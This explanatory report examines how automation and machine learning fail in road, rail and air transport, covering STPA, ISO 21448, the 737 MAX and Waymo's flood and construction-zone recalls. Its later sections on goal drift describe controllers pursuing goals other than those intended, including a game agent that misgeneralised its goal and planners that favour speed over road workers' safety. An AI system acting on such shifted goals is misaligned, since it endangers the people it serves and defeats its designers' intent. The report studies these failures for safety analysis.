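# How AI fails in road, rail and air transport: shifted goals, conflicting rules and unclear responsibility

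## How automation controls cars, trains and aircraft

Automation in transport is the use of machines to do some or all of a driver's or pilot's work. The first automated subway projects date from the 1960s, according to *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without a driver since 1987, according to the National Engineering Policy Centre's *The journey to an autonomous transport system* (2020). Airline pilots have long spent most of a flight supervising an autopilot. Engineers wrote the rules for nearly all of these systems by hand. Artificial intelligence (AI) in transport mostly means machine learning, which is software whose rules come from training on many examples.

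A machine-learning model can make mistakes, such as taking a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Better data and sensors make such errors rarer, but other failures can remain. A controller may pursue a goal that no longer matches the one its makers intended. Two systems may interpret the same traffic rule differently, or give a pilot opposite instructions. After an accident, so many people and machines may have shared the driving that no single person meets the conditions for being held responsible. Knowing how automation divides up the work of control helps explain these failures. *Advancing safety in transport through automation* (2021), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), describes one basic architecture common to all modes of transport.

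### The control loop

Automation controls a vehicle through a loop with four stages: sense, interpret, plan and act. Sensors such as cameras, radar and satellite positioning take raw measurements. Software uses these to locate the vehicle, identify the objects around it and predict where each will move. Planning software then picks a path and a speed. The last stage converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. The loop repeats many times a second with fresh measurements. The user or the service provider chooses the destination outside this loop, as ITF explains.

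In an illustrative case, a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres a second) when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead. Camera and radar record the scene. The interpreting software groups pixels and radar echoes into one object, labels it a pedestrian and predicts that it will cross the lane. The planning software rules out a swerve because a cyclist occupies the next lane, and sets a target speed of zero. The brake controller applies pressure, measures how quickly the car is slowing, and adjusts the pressure. If half a second passes before the brakes take effect, the car travels 7 metres first. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs another 16 metres (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), so it stops 17 metres short of the pedestrian.

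Suppose instead that the interpreting stage switches between "pedestrian" and "shadow" for another 1.5 seconds before it settles on the right label. The car now travels 28 metres before it brakes, which leaves only 12 metres. The label comes too late for the car to stop, and it hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h.

Trains run the same loop with far less to interpret. A train at 160 km/h that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 1.4 kilometres to stop, which is usually further than anyone in the cab can see. Railways therefore rely on signalling equipment to detect which stretches of track hold a train and to show the next one how far it may go. A basic autopilot measures height, speed and heading, compares them with the values the pilots have selected, and moves the control surfaces to correct any difference. It needs no picture of the outside world. The National Engineering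 Policy Centre points out that a self-driving car, by contrast, has to anticipate the behaviour of many other road users with minimal time to decide. This is the main reason machine learning came to the road first.

### Who is in charge

The main distinction in road vehicles is between driver assistance and automated driving. Driver assistance steers and brakes while a human supervises at all times. The ITF stresses that the driver stays engaged throughout the trip and so remains fully responsible for the vehicle. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task within set conditions, such as one mapped district in fair weather, without a human supervising from the driver's seat. Many operators of these vehicles also employ remote assistance staff, who respond to a driverless vehicle's requests for guidance but do not steer it.

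The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from 0 to 5. Levels 1 and 2 cover driver assistance, and vehicles that need no human driver within their set conditions begin at level 4. Level 3 is harder to classify because the automation drives but a person has to take over on request, and ITF leaves it out of its usual definition of an automated vehicle. On an uneventful trip, a passenger might not notice any difference between a very good level 2 car and a level 4 car, but only the level 2 car needs somebody to be watching.

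Railways have a scale of their own, the grades of automation (GoA).

| Grade | Who or what drives | What staff still do |
|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | A driver, by sight | Everything, with no automatic protection |
| GoA 1 | A driver | Everything, but a protection system can apply the brakes |
| GoA 2 | Software, between stations | A driver in the cab gives the order to start, works the doors and watches the track |
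| GoA 3 | Software | An attendant on board handles doors and emergencies |
| GoA 4 | Software | Nobody needs to be on board; a control centre oversees the line |

Several London Underground lines run at GoA 2. On these lines, according to the National Engineering Policy Centre, software starts and stops the train, and the operator judges when it is safe to close the doors. The Docklands Light Railway, whose trains carry an attendant, fits GoA 3. According to OSPE, a Canadian engineers' society, only a few passenger systems had reached GoA 4 by September 2021, including Line 14 of the Paris Metro and the Sydney Metro.

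Airliners have no comparable set of automation levels, because several parties share control at once. The air traffic controller keeps aircraft apart by assigning heights, headings and speeds. The pilots accept those instructions and enter them into the autopilot, which flies them. If two aircraft still come too close, the airborne collision avoidance system (TCAS) issues an instruction to the pilots to climb or descend. TCAS is conventional automation without machine learning. Developers are now fitting its successor, ACAS X, to aircraft with nobody on board. AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* describes US trials of a system built around ACAS X that gives alerts and manoeuvre guidance to a pilot on the ground.

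In a 1983 paper summarised by IET, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that a person's job gets harder as the machine takes over more of it. She reasoned that designers automate whatever is easy to automate and leave people with the hard tasks, which they often have to do just after the system has failed.

### Protection layers and safe states

Any controller can fail, so engineers usually add a protection layer, a separate and simpler system that can overrule the main controller to prevent an accident. This layer only has to recognise a few dangerous conditions and respond to each in a fixed way.

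Rail has the clearest examples, all of them conventional automation. Britain's Automatic Warning System sounds an alert in the cab as the train nears a signal and brakes if the driver does not acknowledge a warning. The later Train Protection and Warning System brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. IET counts both among the technologies that cut the risk from signals passed at danger. The European Train Control System (ETCS) supervises speed continuously, whether a human or software is driving. It works out the highest speed from which the train can still stop before the end of its permitted stretch of track, and brakes the train if it goes faster.

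Automatic emergency braking plays a similar role in cars, but it often relies on the same cameras and radar as the system it checks, so it is less separate than the definition requires. TCAS does this job in aircraft, but on most airliners it cannot move the controls, so it works only if the pilots follow its instructions.

A protection layer also needs somewhere safe to put the vehicle. According to IET, after a major failure a train or car stops, and an aircraft lands or ditches. A stopped train is usually safe because signalling holds the traffic behind it, though a fire in a tunnel is an exception. Stopping is riskier for a car, which may block an ambulance or be hit from behind if it halts in a live lane. ITF notes that accident statistics can hide the risk of rear-end crashes into automated vehicles that brake unexpectedly. Pulling over is better, but the car must then keep sensing,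 planning and steering for some seconds longer despite the failure.

An aircraft has no such safe state until it is on the ground. Its controllers have to keep working after a fault, so builders of passenger planes install duplicate systems that can take over from one another. The National Engineering Policy Centre calls this common practice in aviation and sees other transport modes following.

The harm a failure can do also differs between modes. Participants at the ITF's round table observed that railways are a simpler environment than roads, but that one train collision or derailment could do far more harm than one car crash. They concluded that the tolerance for flawed AI might well be lower on trains than in cars.

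### Where machine learning is in service

As of late 2026, machine learning is widespread on the road. Driver assistance uses it to find lanes, vehicles and people in camera images, and automated driving systems use it in most stages of the loop. Numerous companies now carry paying passengers or freight in driverless vehicles, according to *The Power and Promise of Advanced Automation and Autonomy* (2026) by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Those vehicles remain in special fleets that the technology providers control or manage. The National Academies consider it unclear when, or whether, driverless vehicles will reach private buyers in large numbers.

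In rail, machine learning is used mostly to monitor the railway, while older methods control the trains. The US railroad regulator recently granted freight companies a temporary waiver to test automated track inspection, in some cases in place of inspection by eye. The National Academies also describe research on drones that would patrol the track on their own, and their companion chapter, *The Power and Promise of AI* (2026), adds studies that use video analysis to count violations at level crossings. OSPE credits neural networks, the most common kind of machine-learning model, with bringing trains to GoA 4. That is hard to accept as a general claim, because a driverless train on a sealed line has little need to recognise anything, and Line 14 in Paris opened without drivers in 1998, long before such networks were practical for the purpose.

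Aviation has moved most slowly. AI already supports airline operations, but it is not yet used in safety-critical roles, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) said developers are exploring AI for aircrew and air traffic controller assistance, flight operations support, drones, predictive maintenance and safety data analysis.

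The leading candidate for a certified safety function is PilotEye, a camera system that detects other aircraft. Its developer, Daedalean, has been working with EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify it, according to AIN (2025). The target is design assurance level C, the middle of five levels that rank software by how much harm its failure could do. During that work, AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports a forecast by EASA's AI programme manager that an AI traffic detector might be certified early in 2026. EASA's September paper records no such approval, which suggests but does not prove that none exists.

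The rules for AI in aviation are also unfinished. EASA sorts AI into four levels. At level 0, software gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. Level 1 is assistance, level 2 is cooperation under human oversight, and at level 3 the system operates with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA's guidance of March 2024 covered levels 1 and 2. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. A further draft of the guidance, open for comment until 12 August 2026, covers level 3 for the first time. A month later Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, still described the agency as moving towards requirements for particular domains. In the US, the FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024, as AIN notes.

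According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, trained models are hard to certify because aviation regulators expect a developer to connect each function of the software to a written requirement and to show by testing that the software meets it. No line of code in a trained model corresponds to "recognise an aircraft against low cloud". The developer has only the data, the training method and a record of how often the result was right. The National Engineering Policy Centre gives a different reason, which is that conventional automation is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same outputs, while newer autonomous systems adapt. This contrast is a little too simple and explains the difficulty less well, because a trained network that nobody alters will normally also return the same output for the same input.

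### Ordinary model error

That record is usually an error rate. An ordinary model error is a wrong output of one model on one input, and engineers measure how common such errors are by running the model on test data. If a sign-reading model misreads 8 of 1,000 photographs of road signs, its error rate is 0.8 percent.

A model's error rate is useful for comparing it with another model on the same photographs, but it does not show which signs the model got wrong. Eight confusions between a 50 limit and a 60 limit give the same 0.8 percent as eight stop signs read as something else. Safety engineers have long treated severity as a separate quantity. IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related electronics that IET describes, pairs six categories of likelihood with four of consequence, which run from minor injuries at worst to multiple deaths. A model's error rate helps estimate only the likelihood.

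Tests on single photographs also ignore timing. A car photographs a sign dozens of times as it approaches, and low sun or a sticker on the sign tends to spoil every frame in the same way. If errors occurred independently, two misreadings in a row would have a probability of 0.008 times 0.008, or 64 in a million, and the software could discard the occasional bad frame. Single-photograph tests also don't register when a correct answer arrives late, like the pedestrian label in the braking example.

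Whether a misread sign causes harm also depends on the rest of the system. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars each drives 100 miles and passes 100 signs a day. At an error rate of 0.8 percent, the fleet misreads 800 signs daily. ITF cites a rate of one death per 74 million miles for human driving in the United States. A fleet that matched this rate would average one death every 740 days and misread nearly 600,000 signs in that time. Almost all of those errors would have to be harmless, because a stored map held the correct limit, the planning software gave more weight to the speed of surrounding traffic, or the system read the sign correctly in the next frame.

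The same misreading can also be dangerous in a car with an acceptable error rate. On a motorway, a camera picks up a 30 sign meant for the slip road and the model assigns it to the main carriageway. If the planning software accepts the new limit at once, the car brakes hard from 110 km/h. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on the distance to the lorry behind, which a set of sign photographs doesn't show.

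## The difference between a model error and a system failure

The car in the motorway example braked because its model had assigned a slip-road sign to the main carriageway. The car would have kept its speed if that one output had been correct, so the danger came from a model error. A similar danger could arise if a road crew finished its work and left a temporary 30 sign beside the main carriageway. The model would read the sign correctly and assign it to the correct lanes, the planning software would set the car's target speed to the posted limit, as its designers specified, and the brakes would slow the car as planned. If the lorry driver behind saw that the roadworks had gone and carried on at 90 km/h, the car would be in much the same danger as before, although none of its parts had produced a wrong output.

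The leftover sign has led to a system failure, a dangerous state that arises from how parts interact, even if each part meets its own specification. Engineers call such a state a hazard if it can lead to an accident under some surrounding conditions. Here the hazard is the large speed difference between the car and the traffic behind it.

The test for telling a model error from a system failure is whether the hazard would remain if every model output had been correct by its own specification. If the hazard would disappear, the cause was an ordinary model error, and better data or sensors would help. If it would remain, the cause was a system failure, and a more accurate model would have made no difference. For conventional automation, the same test applies to the output of each component.

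*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a 2012 accident in Moscow in which a system failed although no single component did. The accident involved only conventional automation. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after it lands and are dangerous in the air, so software on the Tupolev airliner kept them locked until switches registered weight on the wheels. The aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. With the reversers locked, the engines pushed the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment. The handbook lists this among accidents in which the problem lay in the design of the system.

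In this test, "by its own specification" must refer to what the designers required of the part before the accident. If the correct output were defined with hindsight as whatever would have avoided the accident, no accident would count as a system failure. If the designers never decided what the part should do in such a situation, the test cannot be applied.

Shifted goals and conflicting rules can both cause harm without a model error. A controller with a shifted goal can detect everything around it correctly and still choose a dangerous action, because that action scores well on the goal it has. Two systems can also conflict when each is correct by its own rules. Unclear responsibility is different because it concerns what happens after the harm, and it can also follow an ordinary model error. It often arises when investigators can't tell whether there was a model error. For example, if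 a driver and a car shared the steering and nobody had specified which of them should react to a given danger, investigators may be unable to show whose output was wrong.

The main safety standards for road vehicles do not group these three failures together. Shifted goals are studied largely in economics and AI research, conflicting instructions in control engineering and human-error research, and responsibility gaps in moral philosophy and law.

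### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the best-known account of accidents in which no part breaks. Leveson (2004) pointed out that most accident models describe a chain of events. These models work well when a physical component fails. For example, moisture corrodes a tank, the metal weakens, the tank bursts and fragments injure someone. An engineer can break this chain with a stronger tank or a barrier. The method assumes that each component behaves the same alone as in the whole system. It also treats failures as random events with a probability, an assumption that Leveson and Thomas reject for software and people.

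Her alternative treats safety as a control problem. A safe system keeps its behaviour within certain limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and an accident happens when the controls fail to enforce those limits. The controls include software and brakes, but also training, company procedures and the law. The book *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) sets out the theory, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step method for applying it to a design.

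Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or damage to a vehicle, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard must be a state of the whole system that its designers can influence, such as a car travelling too fast to stop within the visible distance. Black ice does not qualify because a car's designers cannot control the weather, and brake failure does not qualify because it is only a possible cause of a hazard.

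The second step is to draw a diagram of who commands whom and what information comes back. In the diagram for a driverless taxi, the company's operations centre sits above the automated driving system, which sits above the brakes and steering. Each controller bases its commands on a process model, its internal picture of what it controls, which can be wrong or out of date.

In the third step, analysts check every command for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to a driverless car's command to stop.

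| How the command becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The car drives on into deep water |
| The controller gives it in the wrong context | The car stops on a level crossing |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The car brakes for a pedestrian 1.5 seconds late |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The car stops for a school bus, then moves off while children are still crossing |

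The school bus example resembles the behaviour that led the robotaxi company Waymo to recall its software in December 2025. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA's) *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes that behaviour. NHTSA is the US road safety regulator.

The level crossing shows how the rest of the analysis works. Suppose a taxi's designers have given it the sensible fallback of stopping whenever a sensor degrades. The loss to prevent is death or injury, and the hazard is that the car stands in the path of traffic that cannot stop for it. The analyst writes the unsafe control action as "The automated driving system provides a stop command while the car is on a level crossing", which names the controller, the type of action, the command and the context, and then adds a reference to the hazard. The context matters most, because the same command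 would have been safe 50 metres earlier, whereas on the crossing a train driver would probably see the car too late to stop.

In the fourth step, analysts ask how this could happen. The stored map might lack the crossing, so that the car's process model shows ordinary road. Mud might cover a camera just as the car reaches the rails, and the rule about degraded sensors might contain no exception for railways. The car might have stopped to wait for remote assistance that came late. Analysts also look for correct commands that are not carried out as intended, such as when the car is ordered to stop before the crossing but slides on ice onto the rails.

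The muddy camera is a system failure under this test because the car detects the fault correctly and follows its rule, but the hazard remains. To prevent the hazard, analysts turn the unsafe action into a constraint that the car must never choose to stop on a crossing. The car must then be able to sense enough to roll clear of the rails even when its camera has failed. Analysts would not have found this requirement by improving the car's score on test photographs.

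STPA comes closer than most methods to covering all three failures. Leveson and Thomas include commands that conflict and controllers that share a process without a clear division of responsibility. However, the method is meant to prevent losses and does not settle who should answer for them afterwards. Leveson and Thomas also report that in comparative studies STPA found every scenario that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost, though they developed the method themselves. STPA is deliberately a worst-case method, so analysts can rank its scenarios by the severity of the loss but get no estimate of how likely each one is.

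### Harm without a fault

The car industry's older standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera that stops sending images or a chip that corrupts a number. A car can also cause harm when all its electronics work as built, for example because low sun washes out the lane markings in a working camera's image. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

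The standard traces this harm to two kinds of insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification means the designers failed to say what the car should do in some situation, or specified the wrong thing. A performance insufficiency means the technology could not meet an adequate specification in some conditions. Either can cause no harm until a triggering condition occurs, such as low sun or an abandoned road sign. The standard also covers misuse that designers can reasonably foresee, such as a driver falling asleep while using driver assistance.

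Engineers then sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. For known hazardous scenarios, they change the design or limit where the car may drive. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to deal with, and engineers search for them with simulation, road trials and methods such as STPA. They aim to make both groups small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable, since nobody can show that every hazardous scenario has been found.

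ISO 21448 covers ordinary model errors as well as many system failures, so it does not divide cases the way the test for system failure does. A sign-reading model that occasionally misreads a photograph has no fault in the sense of ISO 26262, because the computer ran the trained network exactly as built. Under the newer ISO 21448, its mistakes count as a performance insufficiency. The leftover 30 sign would count as an insufficiency of specification. The standard mainly concerns the functions of an individual vehicle, and it is less useful when the danger comes from two companies' vehicles meeting or from a thousand copies of the same vehicle.

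### Two cases that are hard to classify

The Boeing 737 MAX crashed twice within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, and 346 people died. Both accidents involved MCAS, which was conventional flight control software. MCAS pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air grew too large, to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On the Indonesian flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots pulled it back up more than twenty times.

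The test gives different results for the sensor and the software. If the sensor had been correct, MCAS would have stayed inactive on both flights, which suggests a simple component failure. But the software met its specification when it responded to the high reading, so correct software did not remove the hazard.

The second answer, that the system failed, explains more. External sensors on aircraft sometimes fail, and Boeing's design let MCAS push the nose down repeatedly because of one such failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots would respond to an unintended MCAS activation without simulating the other alarms that a false reading would set off. The safety assessment therefore relied on pilots recognising the problem quickly, based on tests in a much calmer cockpit than the real one. Boeing's remedy also supports calling this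 a system failure, because it let the aircraft survive a bad sensor reading rather than making the sensor more accurate. Boeing made MCAS compare the two sensors, limited it to one push per event and ensured that pilots could always overcome that push.

Waymo's flooded-road incidents of 2026 are harder to classify because the public record omits the most important fact. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, says that an unoccupied Waymo car came upon an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio during severe weather. Waymo recalled the software on 3,791 vehicles.

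The car evidently detected the water. The failure could still be an ordinary model error if the model underestimated the water's depth. Alternatively, the model may have correctly reported water that might be impassable, and the designers may have specified that the car should slow down for such water and continue. In that case, each part met its specification and the design was at fault. Waymo left the report's field for the cause of the defect blank. In ISO 21448's terms, the flood was the triggering condition, but an outsider cannot tell whether it exposed a weak specification or a weak model.

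The temporary remedy did not keep Waymo's cars out of floodwater. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to bar its cars from places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. A permanent remedy was still under development when the regulator wrote to the company on 11 May, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Later that month, an unoccupied Waymo car stopped in deep water in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued any warning, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. One passenger told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that her taxi first got stuck when it pulled into a flooded church car park for safety.

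Atlanta looks more like a system failure than San Antonio. A rule that keeps cars away from likely floods can work only if information about the flood arrives before the car does, and STPA lists late information among the standard causes of unsafe control. Waymo told AJC that official alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring. It did not answer a question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict. A model error may also have contributed, because a car that judged the water correctly when it got there could have stopped short of it. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco in November and caused traffic jams. Five days later Waymo said it would pause rides across the Bay Area before the next storms arrived,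 according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

### When the same fault is in every car

Several cars got stuck in one storm because they all ran much the same software. An error rate does not show the risk of many cars failing at once. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars meets one difficult sign a day and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of misreading it. The expected number of failures is 0.1 a day. If the faults are independent, one car misreads a sign about every ten days. If a rare condition triggers the same flaw in every car at once, the expected number is still 0.1 a day, but all 1,000 cars fail together about once every 10,000 days.

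| | Independent faults | One common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure on a given day | 9.5 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Chance that all 1,000 cars fail on a given day | Practically zero | 0.01 percent |
| Chance of three years without any failure | Practically zero | About 90 percent |

The shared fault stays hidden for 27 years on average and then stops or misleads the whole fleet in one day. City services could cope with one stranded car every ten days, but a thousand stranded at once might block every route to a hospital. Three years without a failure would also be very weak evidence that no such fault existed.

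Real faults usually fall between these extremes, because the trigger affects only some of the cars. In 2025, a power cut in San Francisco halted Waymo cars in the middle of streets, and in April 2026, at least a hundred taxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic in one city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

Shared faults also weaken backup systems. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million times. If 1 percent of each detector's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as glare on a shared camera, the joint failure rate rises about 100-fold, to one in a million. Separate programming teams do not guarantee independence either. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 separately written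 versions of one program and ran a million tests on them. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

### What a good average shows

Waymo says that over 170 million miles without a human driver, its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, the Los Angeles Times reported. If this refers to the crash rate, it is a reduction of about 92 percent. This average counts harm from every cause, including system failures, so it is good evidence that pedestrians were safer around these cars in the conditions where the cars drove. However, the figures come from Waymo itself and depend on a fair choice of human drivers for comparison.

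Even 170 million miles is too little to establish whether the fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers. At the US average that ITF cites, one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would cause about 2.3 deaths over that distance. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a one-in-ten chance of recording none. The total also combines successive versions of the software, so it is only indirect evidence about the version now on the road.

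A pedestrian crash rate also leaves out other kinds of harm, such as an empty taxi in deep water or a row of stalled cars in front of a fire engine. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo's safety chief cited 12 times fewer pedestrian injury crashes while announcing the recall. The cars could have had that crash record and still passed school buses illegally, because a car that does so usually hits nobody.

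Later in 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways, calling its cars there an "imminent hazard", after cars entered a closed construction zone and one reportedly failed to comply with a police traffic break. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* noted that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling at the time. The order still makes sense, because that rate covered all of Waymo's driving, while the DMV was concerned with a few situations in which a crash at freeway speed could be severe.

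### What learned components add

Much of this is old systems engineering. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are inevitable in systems that have complex interactions and leave little time to intervene. Leveson is more hopeful that good design can prevent them, but she also based her theory on conventional machines. The test for system failure works on the Tupolev and the 737 MAX, though neither had learned components. An engineer could reasonably conclude that AI adds new examples of a familiar problem.

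Machine learning makes system failures harder to analyse, mainly because a learned component's specification is partly implicit. Investigators could compare MCAS with a written account of what it should do. A planner trained on examples of good driving may have no rule about how deep a puddle has to be before the car must stop. Its designers can write such a rule once they have thought of puddles, but until then investigators may be unable to tell whether the system failed, because nobody has decided what the correct output is.

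Identical copies are less new. Every 737 MAX carried the same MCAS, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that a recall in late November 2026 covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. With a learned model, though, the shared flaw may lie in a pattern that no engineer wrote and no reviewer can find by reading the code. Identical copies also let an operator correct the whole fleet quickly. Waymo applied its first flood restrictions to all 3,791 cars on the day of the incident.

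The effects of an update are also harder to trace in a model than in conventional software. When a programmer changes one rule in conventional software, colleagues can read the change and work out which functions it affects. Retraining a model can alter millions of numbers, and may change its behaviour in situations the developers did not mean to affect. A model retrained to stop for floods might also start braking for shallow puddles on a motorway, with a lorry close behind.

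## How a controller's goal departs from the one intended

Goal drift is a growing gap between the goal a system pursues and the goal its makers or the public intended. The goal it pursues is whatever objective best predicts its choices. If a car repeatedly enters lanes that may be closed because it would otherwise have to brake, it prioritises keeping up speed over protecting road workers, even if its designers wanted the opposite. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) uses "goal" more narrowly and argues that a driverless underground train has no goals of its own because it only follows fixed rules. But the engineers who wrote those rules had a goal, and the rules can serve it badly.

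The gap between a controller's goal and the intended one can widen when either goal changes. This happens if a city requires cars to leave more room for cyclists and a fleet's software stays the same. *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (Basir, 2026) leaves this case out and measures drift against a fixed set of acceptable states. A fixed standard is more practical for investigators, because a company could otherwise close the gap by lowering its stated goals.

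### Problems that resemble goal drift

Designers can specify a goal wrongly at the start. Suppose they score a driverless bus only on punctuality. When it runs late, it drives past people waiting at stops. It does this as much on its first day as on its thousandth, because the gap between the specified goal and the intended one, though wide, stays the same.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct specification. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same reward in training, so the training score could not show which goal the agent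 had learned.

A change in input data makes a model's outputs worse without changing its goal. For example, a camera model trained in dry Phoenix may fail to detect lane markings in Denver's snow. Engineers can detect this problem from a rising error rate on new data, but a car's goal can drift while its error rate stays the same.

Organisations can drift towards the safety limit too. The engineer Jens Rasmussen argued in 1997 that pressure to save money and effort pushes everyday work towards the edge of safe operation, and that people often discover the edge only by crossing it. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker developed this idea in *Drift into Failure* (2011). One of his examples is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, a conventional airliner that crashed off California in 2000, killing 88 people, after a poorly greased screw in its tail wore out. Over about three decades, the interval between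 greasings on this family of aircraft had grown from roughly 350 flight hours to 2,550. Only human practice drifted in this case, but a company under similar pressure could also retune its software a little at a time, so that the organisation's drift caused the software to drift as well.

The transport evidence mostly shows controllers whose priorities were wrong, though it is not known since when, and ordinary model errors were usually involved too. A 2025 change in how Waymo's cars treated school buses comes closest to goal drift. No published accident investigation appears to have established goal drift in a learned controller.

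### A planner that adds up costs

Many planners give each possible action a cost and choose the cheapest. The cost is a weighted sum:

C(a) = w₁x₁(a) + w₂x₂(a) + …

Here a is an action, each x measures something undesirable about it, such as delay or the chance of a collision, and each w is a weight that designers chose or that training produced.

In a hypothetical case, a car on a freeway comes up behind slow traffic. Its planner gives braking a penalty of 8, which covers the delay, the discomfort and the risk of being hit from behind. The next lane has cones beside it, and the perception software estimates a 0.2 probability that the lane is closed. If the penalty for entering a closed lane is 30, the expected penalty for changing lanes is 0.2 times 30, or 6, so the car changes lanes. If the penalty is 300, the expected penalty is 60 and the car brakes, even though the perception software's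 output is the same.

That output may well be correct. If one in five such scenes is a closure, 0.2 is the right probability, and a planner with the low penalty will drive into a closure in one of every five. This meets the test for a system failure, because the hazard remains although every model output met its specification.

A controller's goal could drift as engineers adjust the same sum. Suppose passengers complain about jerky stops, and engineers respond by raising the penalty for braking over three releases.

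| Version | Cost of braking | Chance the lane is closed | Penalty | Cost of entering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | Brakes |
| Release 2 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | Brakes |
| Release 3 | 8 | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | Enters |
| Release 3, higher penalty | 8 | 0.2 | 300 | 60 | Brakes |
| Release 3, clearer view | 8 | 0.9 | 30 | 27 | Brakes |

Nobody changed the penalty for a closure, and a test after release 2 would have shown the car still braking. The last row shows why a wrong weight can go unnoticed. Even the low penalty keeps the car out of the lane when the closure is obvious, as it is in daylight, but the car still enters it on a dusty night.

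Raising the penalty also creates risk, because the car brakes for more open lanes. With a penalty of 300, it brakes whenever the chance of a closure exceeds 2.7 percent. Near that threshold, it brakes for about 36 open lanes for every closed one, and each unnecessary stop on a freeway risks a rear-end collision.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote, lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help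 its cars identify closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo's filing with NHTSA attributed this to its software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", not recognising the roadworks, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that his car sped up in a construction zone during a ride in May, despite signs, lights and police in the distance.

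The phrase about priorities closely matches the weighted-cost example. A planner that puts too much weight on avoiding a slow vehicle or debris, and too little on staying out of a closure, would do what these cars did. But because of the "and/or", the fault could lie in the priorities, the recognition, or both. The filing does not name the other hazards, and Waymo left the field for the cause blank, as it did in the flooding recall. Waymo attributed the six Phoenix events to failures of recognition. The May case is therefore mixed, and nothing in the filing suggests that the priorities had shifted over time.

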